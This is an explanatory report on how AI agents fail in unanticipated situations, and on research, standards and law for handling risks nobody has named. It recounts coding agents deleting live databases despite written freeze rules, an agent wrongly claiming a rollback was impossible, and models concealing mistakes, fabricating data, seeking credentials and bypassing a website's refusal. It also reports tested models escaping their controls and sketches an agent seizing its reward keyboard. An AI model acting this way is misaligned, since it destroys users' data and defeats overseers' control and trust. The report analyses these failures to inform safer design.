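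Lack of memory does not seem to explain the breakdowns. The day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day the model's memory filled up, and in a separate test agents with larger memories did worse. Carrying on sometimes helped. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it found that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it went on to make some sales.

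The money lost was simulated, and the breakdown hardly shows in the final balances. Every Sonnet run, including this one, ended with at least $476, more than the average for four of the other models. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of the same kind, observes that final outcomes show little about why agents succeed or fail. The models in the original test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents break down. But coding agents have since made similar mistakes with real data.

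### Replit: a freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

A database query that returned nothing set this off. An empty result is ambiguous, much like the thermostat's zero, because it can mean that there is no data or that the query looked in the wrong place. The agent responded with destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later wrote that it had panicked, but that is weak evidence of the cause. A model generates such explanations afterwards, as it generates any other text, and this agent also got an important fact about the incident wrong.

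Lemkin was relying on a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes to the live system. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, which Lemkin gave eleven times in capital letters. Nothing in Replit's software blocked changes during the freeze, and SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was impossible there. Lemkin had also assumed that the app used separate databases for development and live data, but it had only one. This was an unknown unknown to Lemkin, though presumably not to the engineers who had built the platform.

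The damage was reversible, although the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit had already documented that rollbacks included database changes, according to The Stack (2025). SaaStr describes the agent's claim as a lie, but it also reports that the agent had no access to that documentation, so ignorance would explain the claim equally well. Either way, Lemkin nearly left a working fallback unused because he had asked the agent whether it existed.

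Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS: one call, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token (a digital key) it had found in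 an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and a single call deleted it in nine seconds.

Crane had counted on several safeguards. The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

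When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation warrants the same caution as the statements of Replit's agent, but here the guess is consistent with what the agent did.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees with Crane on the main points and disputes some details. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent directly to Railway's API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately.

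Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, a customer had reported deleting the wrong volume with the same call in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and documented as such, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The danger that surprised Crane eleven days later was therefore a known known to Railway.

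Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off site but does not say whether the recovery used them. On a Saturday before the recovery, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent that day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

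### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking unrequested actions, though the rates remained low. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card adds that the model could persist too long and assume that it may do anything not expressly prohibited. This assumption is the lenient closing rule from the airline case, and it is much riskier for an agent that can delete files than for one that changes tickets.

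Users soon reported lost files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that a handful of investigated cases mostly involved agents with full access to the user's computer and no sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). He attributed the deletions to an honest mistake by the model about which folder it was deleting.

Later in July OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, in which models under test had escaped their intended controls and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation and uploaded files to the public internet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's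 list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October.

Some of these incidents involved ordinary obstacles. One model could not retrieve the earnings data it needed, so it made some up. Another was refused access by a government website and went on to download 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission. Its written reasoning had included doubts, at several points, about whether this was ethical. The website's owners had the refusal as a fallback, and it should have stopped the attempt, but the agent added it to its history like any other result and planned its next step from there.

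Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, but OpenAI often found them only months later. It had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These counts don't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI has not said how many runs they come from. They also don't show that its models are worse than others, because a company that looks harder and publishes more will report more incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists comparable incidents with models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI.

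In January, OpenAI researcher Sheahan (2026) wrote in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise only once models meet the full range of real-world use. Several of the disclosed incidents happened before that stage, during training or testing. Finding problems that early would be good if the tests had been properly isolated, but some of the models were acting on other people's systems. OpenAI says it has since blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation.

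### Calling a human only for something "genuinely novel"

Software companies usually keep an engineer on call to respond at any hour when something breaks. Boris Tane proposes giving most of this work to agents, and has started a company based on the idea. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". Most engineers would be glad not to be woken at night for faults an agent could repair.

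Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that carrying on after an error will work in many cases, but worries about the rest. An agent may try to repair a fault it doesn't understand and make it worse before anyone is called. The engineers then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, possibly while it is still making changes.

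Tane's proposal depends on the agent recognising that a situation is new, and the experiments on unfamiliar inputs give little reason to rely on that. Even a perfect detector of novel errors might have ignored the errors in the three cases, because late deliveries, empty query results and mismatched credentials are common. Nobody had anticipated how the agents would respond to them, so a trigger could instead depend on the agent's next action.

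| Case | Call a human if the error is novel | Call a human before any deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench | Probably no call | No call, since the agent deleted nothing |
| Replit | Probably no call | Call before the database is lost |
| PocketOS | Probably no call | Call before the volume is lost |

The right-hand column assumes that software outside the model enforces the rule. Both coding agents already had similar written instructions and went ahead anyway. As in the airline case, the person would also need enough context, which here means knowing that the volume contains live data.

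Limiting the number of actions an agent can take after an unresolved error would help with slower failures, and it doesn't require the agent to judge anything. Suppose an agent has misdiagnosed a fault, and each further action has a 2% chance of doing permanent damage. The chance of damage is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, after ten actions, and about 64% after fifty. A rule that the agent must call a person after ten actions would have cut short the vending agent's correspondence with the FBI, but it would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, which took only one action.

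A request for help also has to reach somebody. The vending agent repeatedly asked for help from a support team and executives that did not exist. If its designers had given it a working address, one reply telling it to wait for the delivery might have kept the run from failing.

### Narrow permissions and tested backups

Many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the 2026 incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. The argument is even stronger for Replit and PocketOS, because an agent without access to live data can't delete it, however it responds to an error. Nobody has to predict how an error might lead to a deletion. Lemkin came to a similar view after the Replit deletion. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports his advice to be completely sure which data an agent can touch. Crane argues that written instructions are only advisory and that the systems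 an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

Backups protect against mistakes that permissions allow. If PocketOS had kept a nightly copy somewhere else, it would have lost at most one day of bookings rather than facing a three-month gap. Both companies would also have learned a lot from tests that didn't require anyone to imagine an agent with a credential problem. Restoring a test copy would have shown Lemkin that the rollback worked, and a trial deletion would have shown Crane that the backups disappeared with the volume.

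Delaying permanent deletion is perhaps the cheapest protection. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, even when the instruction comes from a program. If customers delete 1% of their stored data each day, the delay requires about 2% more storage. It works regardless of who made the mistake or why, so it would also have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April.

These measures would have contained most of the losses in both cases, but they have limits. Somebody has to know what a permission allows, and Crane did not know what the token could do. An agent that repairs live systems, as Tane proposes, needs permission to change them. And some actions can't be undone, so a company that can restore a deleted table still can't recall a file that strangers have downloaded.

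Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. Replit's *Data recovery* offers Core plan customers seven days of history for their live databases. Lemkin and Crane noticed their losses quickly because the data was gone. An agent that quietly altered a few hundred records might leave no such sign. OpenAI did not learn of three of its June incidents until August or September, long after seven days of history would have expired.

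## A proposed agent that hands over control when the worst case looks bad

The coding agents at Replit and PocketOS guessed when they met something they did not understand. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a theoretical agent that instead plans for the worst case it considers plausible and, if that case looks bad enough, lets a trusted mentor choose the next action. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic version will probably never be the first to cause a disaster that its mentor would avoid, even if nobody has described that disaster to it. None of the systems in the earlier cases had such a guarantee, and the guarantee depends on assumptions that no real system fully meets.

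### How the agent chooses

The agent is a reinforcement learner. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a collection M of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Each model ν has a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After every step, the agent updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

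The designers choose a number β between 0 and 1, which sets the degree of pessimism. The agent takes the models with the largest weights, one after another, until their combined weight exceeds β. Call this set Mᵝ. The agent then looks for the policy (a complete plan of what to do in each situation) with the best worst case in that set:

πᵝ = the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in Mᵝ

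Here V(π, ν) is the future reward that policy π can expect in world ν, with later rewards counting for less.

A second rule decides whether the agent acts on this plan. Let Y be the plan's worst-case value. The agent also has a set of mentor-models, which it weights according to the mentor's past actions. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world. It hands over if

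X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

where Z is a positive random number. The agent therefore asks for help when the mentor looks much better than its own cautious plan, and whenever every plan might turn out to be worthless.

### Three models and two routes

Suppose a warehouse robot can take its usual route or a new shortcut, and has three world-models, A, B and C. Model C is the same as model A, except that all rewards are zero after the robot uses the shortcut.

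| Model | Weight | Value of the usual route | Value of the short cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would take the short cut, because the weighted average is 0.825 for the short cut and 0.585 for the usual route. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β.

| β | Models in the set | Worst case, usual route | Worst case, short cut | Choice |
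| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | A and B (0.95) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Short cut |
| 0.96 | A, B and C | 0.5 | 0 | Usual route |

At β = 0.96 the robot may still hand over. Suppose Z is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, and the robot is sure that its mentor would use the short cut. If the robot draws model A, X exceeds Y by 0.4, which gives a 20% chance of a handover. Model B gives 10% and C gives none, so the overall chance is 17.5%. If the mentor then uses the short cut and still receives a reward, C's weight drops to zero and the robot can use the short cut itself. If C had given zero for both routes, Y would be zero and the robot would hand over every time.

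### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Their performance result compares the agent with its mentor. Let μ be the true world, πᵐ the mentor's policy and θₜ the probability of a handover at step t. Then, with probability 1,

lim inf [V(πᵝ, μ) − V(πᵐ, μ)] ≥ 0 and θₜ → 0.

The agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and handovers become rare. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails pays only ½. For any value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

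Designers can't tell from the result how long this takes. The result also compares the two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent stuck in a bad situation still matches its mentor if the mentor couldn't get out of it either. Cohen and Hutter note that no one can bound the total loss in fully general environments, because some contain traps that an agent cannot escape.

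The safety result covers any event E that a program can recognise within chosen limits on time and memory. Let μ_E be a world that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward ever after. Then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the weight of that world at the start. (The paper splits this weight into two factors.) The proof depends on the fact that, before E has happened, no observation can distinguish μ_E from μ. The two weights therefore rise and fall together, as those of A and C do in the warehouse until somebody uses the short cut. If β is high enough to keep μ_E in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else, or hands over if every plan has a worst case of zero.

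The designers need only an upper limit on how hard E is to compute, not a description of E. Cohen gives the example "everyone is probably about to be dead" in a blog post with the same title as the paper (2020). A disaster a year after the action is also covered, but only if a program within the limits could recognise at the time that the action would probably lead to it.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If A is the true world and the table shows the starting weights, β = 0.96 guarantees only a 20% chance that the robot is never the first to use the short cut, because misleading observations might shift weight to B until C drops out of the set. Raising β to 0.999 increases the guaranteed chance to 98%. If μ_E starts with a weight of one in a million, guaranteeing a 99% chance requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic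 enough for people to trust.

Cohen expects much lower values to prevent one important failure. An agent's rewards might be explained either by how satisfied its operators are or by which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. If the second explanation is true, the agent would get the most reward by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both would leave the keyboard alone, because in the worst case the first is true and seizing the keyboard would dissatisfy the operators. This argument is informal, but it only requires the agent to give the first explanation reasonable weight, which is far easier than keeping a one-in-a-million model in the set.

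As β approaches 1, the agent also almost certainly never takes an action that its mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions within the limits. Developers of language models use a looser constraint of this kind when they penalise a model for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, and they propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead.

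### Where unknown unknowns return

The theorem can cover disasters that are unknown unknowns to the designers, which is a real advance over writing a rule for each danger. But it assumes that the true world μ is in M. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if M contains every world that a computer could simulate. Nobody can run an agent with such a collection, so a working version needs a smaller one, and somebody has to decide what to include.

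Suppose the floor under the usual route is weakening and will collapse on the thousandth trip, and that none of the three models includes this. Even at β = 0.9999, the robot would not foresee the collapse. It already considers every model it has, so more pessimism doesn't help. Bayes' rule divides 100% of the weight among A, B and C however poorly they fit, just as a classifier for cats and dogs has to label an aeroplane as one or the other. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that with independent data, a Bayesian learner whose list lacks the true theory settles on whichever listed theories are closest to the truth. It can therefore become almost certain of something false.

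The other large assumption is about the mentor. The theorem allows the mentor to cause E, and it places no limit on the agent after that. The mentor also has to answer in time, which Waymo's staff could not do during the blackout. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds that the mentor has to take over in whatever situation earlier actions have created. For example, a driver who would never have entered a bend so fast may not know how to get the car through it safely after taking the wheel.

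An agent that asks for help still needs assumptions about the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if no mistake were catastrophic. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues present an agent that performs well and asks less and less often in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. The agent applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so someone has to supply a measure of similarity that stays accurate in unfamiliar situations.

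### "None of the above" as a hypothesis

An obvious repair is to add a hypothesis, "something else", to cover every world that the list leaves out. Philosophers of science call this the catch-all hypothesis, a term Abner Shimony introduced in 1970. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes Shimony's account, in which scientists reason from a limited set of "seriously proposed hypotheses" and enlarge the set as they think of more. The catch-all covers whatever is outside the set at the time. Cohen and Hutter start from the widest possible set instead, but anyone who builds a working version of their agent will have to work from a limited set, as Shimony's scientists do.

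The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists often overlook good alternatives to their most fundamental theories. Darwin, for example, thought that parents' features directly produced those of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. This history of "unconceived alternatives" is a reason to give the catch-all a substantial probability, perhaps 10% or more, but it doesn't show what the missing theory would predict.

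Bayes' rule needs those predictions. Suppose hypotheses H₁ and H₂ have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and the catch-all has 10%. Something then happens that had a probability of 2% under H₁ and 1% under H₂. Let x be its probability under "something else". The new probability of the catch-all is

0.1x ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1x) = 0.1x ÷ (0.015 + 0.1x).

This is zero if x = 0, 40% if x = 0.1, and 87% if x = 1. "Something else" includes worlds in which the event was certain and worlds in which it was impossible, so it doesn't determine x. The evidence shows only that H₁ is now four times as probable as H₂, up from twice.

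Statisticians argued about this in a discussion that Leonard Savage published in 1962. Dennis Lindley was content to reserve a small probability ε for other hypotheses and calculate with the rest. According to the transcript in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), George Barnard replied that the results would then depend on ε, and that nobody could compare probabilities from different experiments if each had its own unspecified alternatives. Another part of the exchange, in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), includes the defence that a "something else" hypothesis is workable if one honestly thinks it rather improbable. That is fair for routine work, but it is hardest to believe that "something else" is improbable in an unfamiliar situation, where a fallback matters most.

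A catch-all doesn't help the agent choose actions either. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers add "something else" with a weight of 5% and, to be safe, give it a value of zero. If the catch-all is in the set Mᵝ, both routes have a worst case of zero and the robot always hands over, and if it is outside the set, it changes nothing. The catch-all can't favour the usual route over the short cut because it makes no prediction about either. Model C can favour the usual route because it predicts disaster only after something new has happened. Cohen and Hutter in effect replace one vague catch-all with a huge number of specific pessimistic models, which is also why their agent needs so much computation.

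### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

Bayes' rule can't add a possibility that was missing from the list, since it had no weight to update. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule for this from assumptions about how people's choices change as they become aware of more. The old possibilities keep their relative probabilities, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes as

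π₁(E) ÷ π₁(F) = π₀(E) ÷ π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events that the person already knew about.

Suppose the robot's designers think of a world D, in which the usual route is worth 0.6 and the short cut 0.8, and give it a weight of 25%. The rule doesn't determine that figure, but under it the other weights must shrink by a quarter, to 60% for A, 11.25% for B and 3.75% for C. A, D and B now cover 96.25%, which is enough at β = 0.96, so C drops out of the set and the robot takes the short cut, although nobody has learned anything about the danger in C. Designers who add models to a pessimistic agent would therefore have to raise β as well.

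In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. Such a person assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be, to the consequence itself, even though it may not exist. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) extends the approach to decisions over long periods.

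This makes a decision possible where the bare catch-all does not. If the known outcomes of the short cut are worth 0.9 on average and there is a 5% chance of an unimagined consequence with a utility of −2, the short cut is worth

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.755,

which is better than 0.6 for the usual route. With a utility of −10 it is worth only 0.355. The theory infers such numbers from a person's choices, so they measure that person's attitude to the unknown. Whether −2 or −10 is nearer the truth remains open.

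### Guardrails and golden handcuffs

Bengio and colleagues apply similar pessimism to single actions. They propose a guardrail that uses a set of theories, one of which is assumed to be true though nobody knows which, and rejects an action if the highest risk of harm estimated under any of them is too high. If even the highest estimate is low enough, so is the true risk. To exclude far-fetched theories, the guardrail ranks them by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept.

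They tested this on a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the theories' estimates. The learner had an advantage that real designers lack, since the true rule was always among its 1,024 candidates. Bengio and colleagues put excessive caution first in their list of open problems and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

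Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a simpler successor to the 2020 design. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible. It maximises ordinary expected reward and hands over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. If there is a probability q that all future rewards will be −L, the expected value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) × q,

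which reaches −1 at q = 2 ÷ (L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for a handover. An agent used to rewards near the top of the range has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose, hence the name "golden handcuffs".

The safety theorem is stronger than the earlier one. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

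for a certain constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. This holds without the earlier "probably", and the required L no longer depends on how complex the true world is. A single precedent need not end the protection either. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must have caused at least the first 36 occurrences of E. There is also a rate for performance: over T steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T to the power ⅔.

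Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the theorem requires, which also raises the limit on safety handovers. The average number of these handovers is at most L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1 ÷ w(μ)), where γ is the factor by which rewards lose value at each step and w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a starting weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about 690,000. The actual number may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will rarely need its mentor.

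Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It will avoid even a beneficial achievement if no mentor could accomplish it and a short program can recognise it. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Replacing the ideal calculation with a learned one

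Neither agent can run as defined. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm goes through every possible future up to a horizon. With only two actions, two observations, three rewards, γ = 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, which allows about 10⁴⁹⁵ futures. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests an approximation in which developers train an adversary to produce a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while fitting past observations almost as well as the best model available. The agent then practises in this world-model.

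If the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent can't act at all. Cohen calls this a graceful failure, which it is for an office assistant but not for a car in the middle of a junction.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines how replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one affects a simplified version of Ebtekar and Cohen's handover rule. The learned agent makes the same decision as the ideal one if the ideal value is far enough from the threshold. The necessary margin is proportional to L + 1, so the large L that the safety theorem requires also makes the decision harder to reproduce. Suwandi cautions that this does not make a larger L less safe overall, because L affects the agent's behaviour in other ways.

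Rare situations are a more serious problem. If η is the predictor's average error per training run and a situation h comes up in a share p(h) of the runs, the error after h can be as large as η ÷ p(h). For a situation seen once in 1,000 runs, that is 1,000 times the average error. In one of Suwandi's examples, the predictor gives a 50% probability to an outcome that is certain, yet its average error can be arbitrarily close to zero. There is no guarantee for situations that never came up in training, and these will include many unanticipated ones.

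A learned agent may hand over control in exactly the same situations as the ideal agent and still be less safe. Suwandi describes two equally likely worlds and two actions, each of which succeeds in one world and fails in the other. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action by convention, but a tiny prediction error makes the learned agent prefer the second. In the first world, the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails, though this is luck, since the results are reversed in the second world. Neither agent ever hands over, so developers who compared only their handovers would find no difference between them.

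## What standards, laws and company frameworks ask about risks nobody has named

Nobody can yet run an agent with a guarantee like Cohen and Hutter's, so developers and regulators rely on written requirements in technical standards, laws and the frameworks AI companies write for themselves. The drafters of all three knew that any list of risks is incomplete, but they treated the unlisted risks very differently. Much of the difference depends on a few words in each text, such as "unknown" or "reasonably foreseeable".

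### Driving scenarios in four areas

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, comes closest to treating unknown unknowns as an engineering task. It concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", which means preventing harm from a car that works as designed. The Cruise crash is a good example, since the car apparently did work as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions.

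Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios according to whether they know of them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: nothing more to do | Area 2: change the design, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | Area 4: harmless surprises | Area 3: search for these scenarios, to make the area smaller |

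When a test drive or simulation reveals a scenario from area 3, the scenario moves to area 2, where engineers can write a rule for it. If the rule works, the scenario moves to area 1. The standard requires engineers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to empty area 3, because nobody could prove that it was empty. Engineers also keep monitoring the cars after sale.

This is more realistic than traditional certification, which, as Rueß and Burton point out, requires a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation. They suggest that engineers aim to be as certain "as reasonably possible", by analogy with the older rule for keeping risks low. That is sensible, but it leaves open how an engineer can tell how much of area 3 is left.

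### Counting events that happened only once

Statisticians can estimate part of the answer with a method that Alan Turing devised while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n runs contain n₁ kinds of event that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run brings a kind not yet seen is about

n₁ ÷ n.

Suppose a robotaxi's testers log every unusual event in 10,000 runs, with at most one per run. Twelve kinds of event, such as a mattress on the road or a loose horse, appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run includes a new kind of event is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%.

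To see why this works, take one run out of the log and check whether its event also appears in the other 9,999. For 12 of the runs it does not, so those runs would have surprised testers who had seen all the others. The algebra gives the same result. If kind i has a probability pᵢ of occurring in a run, the average value of n₁ ÷ n is

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the chance that a run brings a kind of event missing from n − 1 others.

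If conditions stay the same, about 1,200 of the next million runs will involve something that is not in the log. Some of these new events will recur, so there will be fewer than 1,200 different ones. In the invented calculation at the start of the report, 1,000 unanticipated runs in a million led to 95 harmful ones with a fallback. At the same rates, 1,200 would lead to 114. Testers can use this method to estimate the number of unanticipated runs, but not the other numbers in the calculation, such as how often the fallback's trigger fails.

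The estimate doesn't measure severity. All 1,200 runs could involve harmless oddities, or one could involve a person trapped under the car. The estimate also fails if conditions change, so 10,000 summer runs in Phoenix are a poor guide to a winter in Boston. Chance affects it too, since the testers could easily have found 7 or 18 such kinds instead of 12.

The result also depends on how the testers sort events. If they log a horse and a deer separately instead of as "animal on the road", they have two kinds that occurred once rather than one that occurred twice, and the estimate rises. They also have to recognise that something new has happened. Cruise's software recorded its collision as a side impact, so an automatic log might have filed it with familiar events. An event missing from the log is not necessarily an unknown unknown, because the designers may have written a rule for loose horses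 without ever meeting one.

The method is most useful for checking whether a search is making progress. If 12 kinds have occurred exactly once after 10,000 runs and 15 after 100,000, the estimated chance that the next run produces a new kind has fallen from 0.12% to 0.015%.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" risks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires less on unknown risks. Article 9 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or grade exams. Providers must identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable" risks of using the system as intended, and consider foreseeable misuse. They must also evaluate other risks revealed by data they collect after release. Article 9 therefore does not require them to address an unknown unknown until somebody has noticed it in use.

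"Reasonably foreseeable" covers more than the provider foresaw. A company can't escape the duty by failing to think of something obvious. By this test, Waymo's overload in the San Francisco blackout was foreseeable, since two law professors had described the problem nine weeks earlier. The gap in the airline's rules was probably foreseeable too, since experienced travellers knew about it.

The Act also requires fallbacks. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The drafters assumed that such a state exists. An exam-grading program can halt safely, but a heating system in a Finnish winter may have no safe way to stop.

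Article 9 would have applied to few of the cases in the earlier sections. Cars have their own approval rules, and airline service agents and coding agents are not normally high-risk systems under the Act. The article was originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

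Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to do this. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. They must also run a structured process to look for others.

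*Safety Security Framework* (2025), by the research group METR, is a sample policy under the Code for an imaginary developer. The developer assesses the four listed risks and looks for others, but it defines systemic risks as those that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm". The Code still handles unknown unknowns better than Article 9 because the search takes place before release, but a company can carry out every step of that search and find nothing.

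What is reasonably foreseeable also depends on what experts agree on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is little stable scientific consensus about general-purpose AI, and that most AI risk standards were written before general-purpose AI existed. An AI developer can look up much less than a bridge builder can about what a competent engineer should foresee, so a court would find it harder to decide what the developer should have known.

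### Who bears the rest

A provider that missed a risk may still have met every duty under Article 9 if the risk was not reasonably foreseeable. The person harmed bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why this problem grows as systems become more autonomous. Regulators hold organisations responsible on the assumption that organisations can predict and control the risks of their activities. Courts can treat an AI agent like an employee or a machine, but either way legal responsibility depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the organisation took. This makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what a less predictable system does.

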